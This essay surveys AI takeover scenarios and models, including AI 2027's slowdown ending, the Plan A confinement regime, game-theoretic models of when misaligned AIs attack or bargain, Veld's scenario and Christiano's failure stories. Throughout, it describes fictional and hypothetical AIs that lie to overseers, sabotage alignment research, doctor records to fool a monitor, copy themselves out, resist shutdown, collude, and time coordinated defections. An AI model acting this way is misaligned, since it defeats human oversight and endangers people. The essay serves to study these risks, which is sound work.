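*AI 2027* has a second ending, which splits from the first at the committee's vote in October 2027. The committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down, because two of its ten members vote differently.

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies have been communicating. Half a million copies now have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker AI systems can read everything. Many have to make up new lies to support old ones, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector.

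OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. All the versions claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, a lie simple enough for each to choose without consulting the others. When the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings, and that it hid this so that it could use the knowledge to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

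OpenBrain gets the conclusive evidence only after the vote, and because of it. The committee slows down on suspicion here, whereas in the race ending it in effect demands proof first. OpenBrain could also have undone the committee's first step within days if Agent-4 had turned out to be innocent.

The slowdown still sets OpenBrain back. Agent-4 could make AI research go seventy times as fast, while its replacement, Safer-1, makes it go only twenty times as fast. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it thinks in English, so people would soon notice if it plotted anything. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. To compensate, the President shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Researchers use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is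 both readable and aligned, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligent system, Safer-4.

This ending also has a decisive moment, when the alignment team knows it would discover any misalignment in Safer-4 too late. AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and some researchers beg for more time. From about that point, Safer-4 could probably take over if it tried, and Americans keep control because taking over isn't one of its goals.

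In the slowdown ending, China's leaders also lose control to an AI that waits until it can win. In June 2028, American diplomats tell them that China's superintelligent system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer tests designed by Safer-4. The Chinese have older models run the tests in their own data centers, where DeepCent-2 may have been handling security for some time, and the results indicate that it is aligned. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources of space. Around 2030, the two superintelligences help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup that they have been planning for years.

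### Would Agent-4 sit still?

Max Harms, writing in his own name in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". His main objection is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would know that a committee might shut it down, and would prepare. Harms expects it to take control of the machines it runs on, copy itself elsewhere as a precaution, and set up dead-man's switches that go off if OpenBrain tries to get rid of it. If a scandal led to its shutdown anyway, he thinks it would campaign for recognition as a person, and that countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it.

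The four-period model gives this objection some support, because in it an AI whose odds were improving waited only if the risk of replacement was below one third. Agent-4 faces a committee that splits 6–4, and the story treats both results as possible, so Agent-4 has good reason to act before the vote. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that Agent-4 might try to escape after all, for instance if it found Agent-5 hard to align, or if it expected the race with China to make any punishment hasty and ineffective.

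But if Harms is right, the race ending also becomes less likely. An AI that breaks into its own servers and copies itself abroad can be caught, which would be far better evidence than a noise test. People would have more warning than they get in either ending, though Harms doesn't think it would help them much. He expects that by August 2027 several systems at about the level of Agent-3 will have tried to escape, fallen for traps or lied to their operators, and that almost nobody except alignment researchers will care.

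His remaining doubts are mostly about people. He thinks political leaders would ask for better oversight when they needed a different kind of mind, because they are used to managing humans. He expects that a country that paused alone would fall behind, and that if America and China both paused, some developers would take their models to other countries. He also worries about how OpenBrain finds a safe model, because developers who keep choosing systems that look safe may end up with systems that are good at looking safe.

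The *AI 2027* team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either path. In the 2026 variant with rival companies, published by AI Futures Project, the team later considered the possibility that Agent-4 would resist a shutdown.

### A treaty that moves the date

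In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the course that it does recommend, which it calls Plan A. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the message as people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. This suggests that the plan also postpones the moment when AI could first win, though that depends on the plan's details, because AI might be able to win before it is superintelligent, or people might build a superintelligence that could never win.

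Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself here, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, America and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both countries can inspect. Companies keep training AI there, but only up to a limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the limit at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and set billions of these AIs to work on alignment and most of the world's other problems.

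The plan relies on keeping these systems locked in and doesn't assume that they are aligned. The data centers' connections to the outside are so slow that an AI would need decades to send out a copy of itself, and guards search everyone who comes and goes for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the locked-in systems do and report anything suspicious to people, who can also read the locked-in systems' reasoning. If an AI escapes, people are ready to bargain with it. Alexander writes that none of this would hold a true superintelligence, which is why nobody builds one during these years.

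Around 2040 in Plan A, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but if one of them tried to launch the missiles for no reason, an AI would refuse. If people have misjudged the systems, the systems could probably take over, and nobody could reverse it. The decisive moment therefore comes at the handover, if not before, however long superintelligence takes to follow. In the story it follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says that this is only for the sake of the narrative, and that the systems could take until 2100 if they needed to.

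The plan can't delay this forever, because the treaty might not last. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also assumes that China has hidden the missing 1.5% of the chips and is using them to build a military AI. The team estimates that this project would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That is enough time for the plan, but not for an indefinite delay. It also gets easier, as chips and algorithms improve, to train a dangerous system on equipment that inspectors would never find.

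This last problem came up in an online discussion of *AI 2040*. One critic thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. If so, guarding the big data centers wouldn't protect anyone, and the decisive moment could arrive years early in an unmonitored place. The critic wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries. Others replied that Plan A already tries hard to slow progress in algorithms, and that two governments sharing a secret algorithm could each use it without telling the other. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them, and said that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the document, might even be better than Plan A.

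The decisive moment could also come early inside the guarded data centers. The decision to hand over power in 2040 depends on years of alignment research, most of it done by the AI systems of the 2030s. Without escaping, misaligned systems could do what Agent-4 did and produce research that looks sound but leads people to trust the wrong successor. If such sabotage would probably succeed in 2036, the decisive moment comes then, while the systems are still confined and four years before people hand over power.

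Plan A has a better defense against this than OpenBrain had. Before people rely on the systems' alignment research, they try to make sure the systems won't fake it. They can read the systems' reasoning, and they don't have a competitor two months behind them as a reason to ignore a bad sign. Monitors from other companies and countries also watch the systems, which Agent-4 did not have. These monitors help only as long as they would report a plot rather than join it, and DeepCent-2 joined one in both endings of *AI 2027*.

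## Rival AI systems that attack early or bargain

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can wait because it designs its own successor. Most AI systems wouldn't have that advantage. If a system's developers are about to replace it with one that has different goals, or a competitor's system is about to overtake it, its chances of success may never improve. It might attack early, which would probably fail and give people a warning. It might also threaten to attack in order to get a deal, and people could then permanently lose much of their power to AI systems that were unlikely to win a fight.

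### Why slow takeovers might be noisy

One skeptic of slow, secret AI takeovers has argued in an online forum that repeated failed attacks would accompany them. The argument assumes, as warnings about AI commonly do, that advanced AI systems will pursue fixed goals without limit, though the skeptic doubts this. An AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips threatens people, but it also threatens an AI whose goal is to turn it into pencils, because they can't both succeed.

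The argument also assumes that taking over the world is hard enough that even a capable AI needs years to prepare. During those years people keep building AI systems, and each one is a new rival. Updated versions of the same system are rivals too. If version 1 aims to make blue paperclips and a bug fix leaves version 2 aiming to make red ones, a takeover by version 2 does nothing for version 1's goal.

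How long an AI should wait then depends on how fast its chance of defeating humanity grows compared with the number of AI systems. In the skeptic's simplest model, an AI that defeats humanity must next fight the other AI systems, and each system is equally likely to win. Its overall chance is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI starts alone and has a 1% chance of defeating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AI systems grows by half, its overall chance peaks at 5.9% in year seven, when it is certain to defeat humanity but has sixteen rivals. If it also had a quicker plan with a 50% chance of defeating humanity in year three, it should use that plan, because its overall chance would be 14.8%.

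If the growth rates are swapped, the AI's overall chance of success starts at 1% and falls by a quarter every year, so it should attack at once. The same is true of an AI that starts with a one-in-a-million chance. The systems with the most reason to attack early are those that improve slowly, which are also the most likely to fail. In the four-period model, rivals that double in number every period have the same effect as a 50% risk of replacement.

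An AI may also attack too early by mistake. The skeptic simulated 1,000 AI systems that each guess how many years they need to prepare. The correct answer is ten years, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, the first attack still typically comes too early, after about 7.5 years.

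The simulation's result depends a good deal on treating the guesses as independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so they might behave more like one system than like a thousand. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay about the same dilemma, guessed that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational. If so, the reckless attacks would come from weak systems, and people might find them more funny than frightening. The skeptic concedes that a feeble first attack could make people complacent, but thinks they would recognize the danger if each attack was a little stronger than the last.

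A cleverer AI might arrange for a rival to attack and kill a few hundred people, so that governments restrict new AI systems but keep the ones that seem safe. People would learn from the attack that AI can be dangerous, and the AI that arranged it would gain time.

### Reasons to hold back

AI systems might cooperate instead of racing each other, but the skeptic thinks such alliances would be unstable because whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Suppose two AI systems each have a 50% chance of eventually winning if both wait. If only one strikes, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both strike, each has a 20% chance. Each does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up worse off than if both had waited. An AI might also betray its allies to people, who would then trust it more. And if one AI came close to winning, all the others would have a reason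 to help people stop it.

This trap disappears if the AI systems can bind themselves. Two paperclip makers could agree to make 70% red paperclips and 30% blue ones, with the split depending on their strength. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni considers AI systems that can commit to a bargaining strategy and prove to each other that they have. One system might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise refuse to accept less than half. Such commitments can prevent a war or start one. If one AI has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, neither can back down, and each does whatever it has planned for that case, which may be to fight.

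Rivals may also prefer defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model a leading AI that wants to disable a second one before it can protect itself. The attack works if the leader finishes preparing it before the second AI, which starts later, finishes preparing a defense. If an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind, the leader has roughly a 0.3% chance of succeeding. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the leader almost certainly succeeds. In their model, a leader that knows it is ahead will usually attack. But an AI that has many rivals and doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because it would have to beat them all and any of them might already be preparing to attack it.

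This weakens the argument that there would be a stream of early attacks. But it isn't very reassuring, because an AI that secures itself against other AI systems may also become harder for people to switch off.

Even if nobody replaces an AI, its goals may not last. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI still in training, whose goals might change with every round. Such an AI would compare how fast its goals are drifting with how fast its odds of taking over are improving. If it learns to protect its goals before it has a realistic chance of taking over, it can wait. Otherwise the first attempt will be rushed, and the system making it may still be worse than people at many tasks.

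An AI may also be too weak and too closely watched to try anything. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which CoCo-Q, a misaligned AI, automates software engineering at a leading company in March 2028. CoCo-Q wants power but knows it can't overpower the company, let alone humanity. It finds security holes in its data center but no plan worth the risk of getting caught. It mostly does what it is told, though it sometimes sabotages safety research that is hard to check. It knows its time is short but never attempts a takeover, so people get no warning from it. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned system, CoCo-R, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

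In the skeptic's model, CoCo-Q should have attacked anyway, because a tiny chance of success is better than none. That follows only if CoCo-Q has nothing to lose and no other way to get anything it wants, and people could offer it another way. In an example from Redwood Research, if an early AI commits sabotage, people have a 50% chance of keeping control, the early AI has a 1% chance of gaining it, and later AI systems have the other 49%. If the early AI cooperates, people's chance rises to 90% and the later systems' chance falls to 10%. People could promise the early AI 2% of the future's resources if it cooperated and they stayed in control. Its expected share would then be 1.8% instead of 1%, and people's would be about 88% instead of 50%.

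There may not be much time to make such a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that in a very fast takeoff, one jump in ability could take an AI from being so weak that its developers don't need a deal to being so strong that they can't offer it enough. The developers might also lack the authority to promise anyone a share of the future.

### Agent-4 with competitors

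Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project follows an AI that is running out of time. OpenBrain leads its American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and all three face pressure to rush their systems to market. In the spring of 2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's system, Neuro-2, to update the software for its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 makes the software faster by removing a safety check that rarely triggers. Under heavy load, the software lets extra doses through, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph learns from its logs that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers.

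Neuro-2 had learned in training that speed earned rewards, and it wasn't trying to seize power. The deaths still serve as a warning. NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress requires the leading companies to give the government access to their models for security testing. Officials are also readier to act when a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks in October.

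By then, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, because it expected that OpenBrain might shut it down. It preferred this to escaping alone, which would have left it with little computing power and no allies. Even the hackers don't know that Agent-4 helped them. At the Chinese company DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already runs most of the company's research. The two systems spread hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's work, so that neither can seize power without the other.

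In Washington, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has doctored its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts can't be sure. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to a handful of crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers.

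On November 5, Agent-4 posts itself all over the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. America threatens sanctions and offers 15% of its AI computing power, to be shared among countries that let inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4 for minor tasks.

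Agent-4 secretly helps hackers and terrorists, and some governments then turn to it for help against crime. By late November, many of its hosts let it choose targets for their drones and missiles. It has hidden back doors in other countries' military software, and a few terrorist groups have started making viruses that it selected.

### Three quarters of space for a 10% chance

By this point, Agent-4 and DeepCent's system, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. Waiting would lower their odds, because America's far greater computing power will soon make Elara-3 much more capable than they are.

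The skeptic would expect an attack when a 10% chance is about to shrink. Agent-4 and Deep-2 first try to start a world war. On December 4, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if America doesn't stop advancing its AI. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two systems then contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Under the deal they reach, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% for America and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about an AI arms control treaty.

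Agent-4 and Deep-2 never reach a decisive moment. They know they would probably lose a war in December. But by the end of 2028, most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, an AI the three systems designed to enforce both the public treaty and the private deal. From then on, people can't realistically get the other three quarters of space back. Consensus-1 itself may be in a position to take over, and nobody can be certain it won't. Even its designers aren't entirely sure they gave it the goals they intended.

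Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses a model from political science that helps explain the bargain. Two sides dispute some resources, and a war would destroy part of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

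By that reckoning, a 10% chance of victory should be worth no more than 10% of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75%. For Elara-3 to prefer the remaining 25% to a war it has a 90% chance of winning, it would have to expect the war to destroy at least 72% of what it cares about. Veld's explanation is that Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of war and, like the people it represents, would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything, while the other two care little about Earth and will gamble for a larger prize. This explanation is at least possible in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. An AI's chance of winning is therefore a poor guide to how much it can get, because it may get far more if its opponents fear a war more than it does.

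Goldstein explains that such bargains often fail because a side that is growing stronger may break the deal later, which gives the other side a reason to attack before then. Since AI is the side that keeps improving, he mostly worries that people will attack it, or that it will strike first because it expects them to. In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are falling behind, and they have to worry that Elara-3 will become superintelligent and take everything. The treaty addresses this by halting AI progress. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, at great cost, until they have enough chips that can run only Consensus-1.

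Veld adds in a note that the deal could have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and started a world war. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who advised him, found the story a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thought America might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. He still took the story seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his team runs.

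The result also depends on how quickly Elara-3 catches up. Veld believes that with more time, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have found the attacks that are hardest to defend against and eventually taken over. So if Elara-3 had needed longer to overtake them, the story might have had an ordinary decisive moment. Veld is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and without an aligned Elara-3, people would have had no capable AI on their side.

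Before the deal, people in this story see the hospital deaths, the leaked memo, an AI that posts itself online after its shutdown, and a drone strike, but no failed takeover. These warnings get Agent-4 shut down in America, but they come too late to stop it from spreading.

### Many AI systems under one law

In *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander imagines power spread more widely. No single AI gets far ahead of the others, and people hand much of the economy over to millions of AIs. CCF stands for Compute-Centric Framework, a forecasting report by Tom Davidson in which takeoff is fast but continuous.

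In one of Alexander's stories, the AI systems are slightly misaligned in many different ways. They come to control most of the economy, but they keep something like the existing laws because they find them useful for dealing with each other. People become poor and have little influence, but the same laws protect them. Alexander compares their position to that of Native Americans in the United States today. Kokotajlo, whom he consulted, gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

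If all these AI systems acted together, they could probably overpower people long before the story ends. Some may hold back because they fear that if the others can take away people's rights, their own could be next. People can also deter an attack for a while if they can do so much damage in defeat that seizing what little they have left isn't worth a fight. Alexander expects this deterrent to disappear around the time AI becomes vastly more capable than people. In his story, people may therefore be safe for some time after the point at which they would lose a war, and the main danger begins when they can no longer do enough damage to deter one.

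The number of AI systems may matter less than the number of different goals they have. Alexander reports Kokotajlo's view that all copies of one company's model might share the same basic values. Three to ten companies would then produce three to ten factions, each acting largely as a unit. These factions could make treaties with each other and would have little need for laws that protect individuals, including people. Shared values are also a problem for the skeptic's argument, since a million copies with the same goals have no reason to race each other.

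Alexander also suggests an amnesty for AI systems that admit they are misaligned. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, might get a million of them for turning itself in. Researchers could then interview it, find out what went wrong in training and recall the other copies, so they would get a warning without an attack. He says this would never work on an AI that could take over the world by itself, but an AI whose only other options are serving people or joining a faction might prefer the reward.

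Alexander thinks AI systems could end up in charge without ever rebelling, though he doesn't rule out a rebellion. People could lose control by handing more and more of the economy and the military to AI, and they might see this happening and still be unable to stop. He compares this to Native American leaders who were losing a war and sometimes invited the British in, after which their enemies had to turn to the French. America might put AI in charge of a few important things to get ahead of China, and China might do the same. He expects any such struggle to fit into the three or four years of takeoff, leaving little time to negotiate a way out.

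## Christiano's two failure stories

*What failure looks like* starts close to Alexander's picture, in which people hand AI one job after another and find that they can't take the jobs back. In Christiano's world, AI has spread through the whole economy before anything goes badly wrong. He was arguing against the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. One of his stories, which can be called the measurement story, is a slow decline in which AI systems pursue measurable targets that are poor substitutes for what people want. In the other, the breakdown story, influence-seeking systems hit their targets only while that is the best way to gain influence.

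Both stories assume that researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. In 2019, Christiano's median expectation was that researchers would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected some mixture of the two stories. This section treats the stories separately because only the breakdown story includes a threshold.

### Getting what you measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages on people like him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can check next week whether he decided well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it improves our ability to pursue easily measured goals more than our ability to pursue others.

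Police departments have had this problem without AI. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system American departments use to track crime and police activity, which affects officers' pay and promotion. At first it made cities much safer. But officers could also improve the figures by not recording crimes, and many did. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

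In the measurement story, AI systems do this with better tools. Automated law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and intimidating anyone who complains. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to do good with their money, and their advisers persuade them that it is working.

People can fix such problems for a while. A police chief who learns that officers aren't recording burglaries might survey households instead, and if the new system learns to influence survey answers, she can look at insurance claims. Each repair works because somebody has understood how the last measure failed. As the economy gets more complicated, fewer people can understand these failures, so people hand the job of choosing measures to AI as well. But they still have to judge that AI by something they can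 measure, such as public trust in the crime figures. Eventually, any large reform would lower the scores of millions of AI systems, and their combined efforts work against it.

Christiano gives several reasons why no particular day would convince everyone that things had gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense that something is off and support populist reforms, but these are badly aimed. A country that slows down soon falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. No new fact settles the argument among well-informed people, who disagree in good faith because people really are getting richer for a time and an AI-run company that lobbies against the public interest looks much like one run by humans.

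This is a claim about what people would agree on, and something irreversible could still happen without their noticing. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano said that a takeover by force would follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He wrote about the earlier period because it contains the last chances to do anything. He suggested that what happened in 2048 and 2049 might hardly matter to someone looking back from 2050.

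### Can the slow checks catch what the quick ones miss?

One critic doubted that AI systems could keep fooling their judges for so long. Training needs an enormous number of judgments, so each one has to be quick. After a system's release, people, and perhaps whole academic fields, can spend years studying its effects. A system that has learned to pass quick checks has had no practice at passing these slower ones, so they should expose it.

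Christiano replied that developers would look for training methods that also did well on the slow checks, because they use those checks to decide which systems to keep. Extending training to longer tasks might also be a small step. If training can cover tasks lasting from a second to a month, it already spans six powers of ten, and going from a month to two years adds only about one more. But the outcomes people care about may come much later, since a decision can look good after a week and after a year and still look terrible after a century.

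Christiano and the critic disagreed about what a system learns from being judged. The critic thought the system would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because it sees the instructions but not the score. Christiano thought it was at least as natural for the system to learn to do what the judge will rate highly, which earns a higher score whenever the judge can be fooled. Neither claimed to know how such training would turn out.

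Even if the judges are fooled for years, people might still fix the problem later. Clarke lists what could stop them. A police department that gives up its AI will look worse than neighboring departments, executives who profit from AI will lobby against restrictions, and critics will have only a vague complaint against excellent statistics. These obstacles delay a repair, but two others could make it impossible. Once AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, people may close the medical and law schools and lose the skills they would need to take the work back. The AI systems may also resist, because a repair would lower their scores.

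Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and a tribe that refused to trade risked facing neighbors with guns. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. By 1872, the British had a great deal of power over its future. It would be hard to name the year in which the Māori lost control, but the process didn't stay peaceful, as the British also broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars.

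In a later debate, another critic argued that only one of Clarke's obstacles, resistance by the AI systems, could make the failure permanent. People who depend on a bad system can otherwise replace it with a better one, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation system that only maximized clicks. If this is right, the measurement story does have a decisive moment, which is the first time the systems could successfully resist being replaced. But the argument holds only if people can still tell which replacement is better, and in the measurement story they are losing that ability.

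### Good behavior as a route to influence

The breakdown story starts with AI training, in which developers search through a vast number of ways of thinking and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because a high score gets it released and trusted with more. Developers therefore can't use scores alone to distinguish it from a system that does what they want.

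Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for worry is that very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers have in mind is a narrow target. A reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to get good scores by scheming. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

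Such systems would be difficult to find and remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. An inspector has to know something that the inspected system doesn't, so when AI can outthink people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and their training may have given them the same flaw.

Adding safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai start from the premise that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, which is why the field increasingly relies on several at once. If three safeguards each miss one plot in ten and fail independently, together they miss one in a thousand. If they always fail under the same conditions, together they still miss one in ten.

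### How dependence sets the threshold

Early in the breakdown story, AI systems sometimes fail spectacularly. An automated company takes its investors' money and runs. A law enforcement system that is about to be decommissioned starts seizing resources to defend itself. People can deal with these cases because everything else still works.

A correlated automation failure is one in which many automated systems stop doing their jobs at about the same time, for related reasons. The more people rely on those systems, the harder it is to recover, and past some point they couldn't. Before that point, a collapse would end with people switching off an influence-seeking system. After it, the system can expect to have more influence following a collapse than it would get by continuing to behave. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the system's situation changes while its goals stay the same.

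A crisis can bring this point forward. Suppose a country can recover from losing up to 40% of its essential services at once in peacetime, but only up to 25% in wartime. The share that would fail together is 20% today and grows by two percentage points a year. In peacetime, the country could recover from a correlated failure until year ten. It could also recover from one during a war in year two, but by year three the share is 26%, and a failure during a war would be permanent. If that war ends within a year and nothing has failed, the country could again recover from a failure until year ten, provided peace lasts. This is one reason Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The other is that such a shock could start the failure.

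He describes the collapse as a cascade. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock. Their failures push other systems into conditions unlike those they trained on, and more of them go wrong. Frightened people also make mistakes. Some systems are malfunctioning and others are exploiting the disruption, and it may be difficult to tell which is which. At the time, the collapse could look like the ordinary breakdown of a complicated society, but afterwards people are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they can't get rid of.

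### Why no conspiracy is needed

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) explained how AI systems that had never made a plan together might all turn on people at once. He compared this to a coup. People have reason to join only if they expect the government to fall, so whichever outcome everyone expects is the one that happens. An AI system likewise has a reason to defect only if it expects enough others to do so, and a shock can change all of their expectations on the same day.

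In a simple example, eleven AI systems run a country's essential services. One is loyal, and each of the others will defect once it sees enough other systems defect. The most eager needs to see one defection, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, which needs ten. None will defect first, so all eleven behave perfectly for years. Then a cyberattack makes the loyal system malfunction. The most eager system mistakes this for a defection and defects too. The next system now sees two apparent defections and joins, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have defected.

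If the third most eager system had waited for four defections instead of three, the cascade would have stopped at three systems, and the country would probably have recovered. Before the cyberattack, nobody could have told the two cases apart from the systems' behavior.

In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but nobody worries about this because leaders cannot coordinate it and have little to gain. Similarly, he argued, the most influential AI systems have the most to lose from a collapse, so we should expect them to police the others. The reply was that such things have happened without much coordination, as in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time, and that AI systems might also fear that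 people would eventually take their influence back. Ngo still thought that coordination would be hard for systems about as powerful as today's companies, though fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

His point about having something to lose fits into the coup comparison. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to a system, a failed one is worth 0, and carrying on as before is worth something in between. A minor system that values carrying on at only 0.1 will join any revolt with more than a 10% chance of success. A system that already runs the national power grid and values carrying on at 0.8 will join only if the chance is above 80%. So the important systems hold back, and they may help crush a small revolt. But if enough minor systems revolt first, the odds of success may rise until the important ones join too.

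### When the break would come

By the definition used here, the decisive moment in the breakdown story comes when a joint defection would probably succeed, and its timing depends on events as well as technology. In the wartime example, if enough of the systems that would fail together are influence-seekers, the moment comes on the day war breaks out, provided that is in year three or later, or in year ten if peace lasts. The point of no return comes earlier because Christiano thinks only a large and expensive effort to reduce reliance on automation would protect people, and that effort would take time. If it takes two years and war breaks out in year four, the country's last chance to begin is in year two, when it could still have survived a war.

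The attack would probably come soon after the decisive moment. Replying to Carl Shulman, who thought the essay understated the role of military force, Christiano wrote that "failure should happen soon after it becomes possible". In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, about two and a half years pass between the point of no return and the attack. The difference seems to come from the number of independent systems. Consensus-1 can wait for better odds because no other system will disrupt its plan. In the breakdown story, no system can make the others wait, and a malfunction may start the cascade before any system would have chosen to start it.

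Christiano said in his talk that AI systems also pass the threshold in his optimistic futures. They could take over by acting together, but people don't let things get that far until they are confident that the systems won't try. In February 2023, he thought the threshold was still some way off, because people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system in the world had turned on them at once. He considered the whole scenario plausible, with a likelihood in the tens of percent. One later reader of the essay lowered their credence in it because it leaves so much open, including whether the systems would need to control armies or infrastructure for a failure to be permanent.

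*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, is an attempt to put both of Christiano's mechanisms into equations. It divides the work that AI does to build new AI into cooperative work, which makes future systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder. Cooperative systems produce some uncooperative ones by accident, and monitors find and correct part of the problem. With the group's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. In the typical run that goes wrong, the share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest runs, this takes about five months.

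No single event decides the outcome in this model, but a sudden break is still possible. The model tracks how much of the work is uncooperative and leaves out what happens to a society in which that share is high. In the example with eleven systems, the systems could have grown gradually more eager to defect for years before one malfunction brought everything down.

### How good repairs remove the warning

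Christiano expected people to understand this danger in general terms and still not act on it. Because the size of the risk is hard to estimate and prevention may be expensive, they might wait for a clear warning shot. But they would also be correcting small failures as they came up, and if they did this well, he thought, there might never be a medium-sized failure to serve as that warning.

Suppose a company runs four influence-seeking systems. One will misbehave whenever it sees a 20% chance of getting away with it, and the others wait for 50%, 80% and 99%. The company catches and replaces the boldest system first, then the second and the third. Incidents fall to zero, and the company is left with the system that acts only when it is almost certain to succeed.

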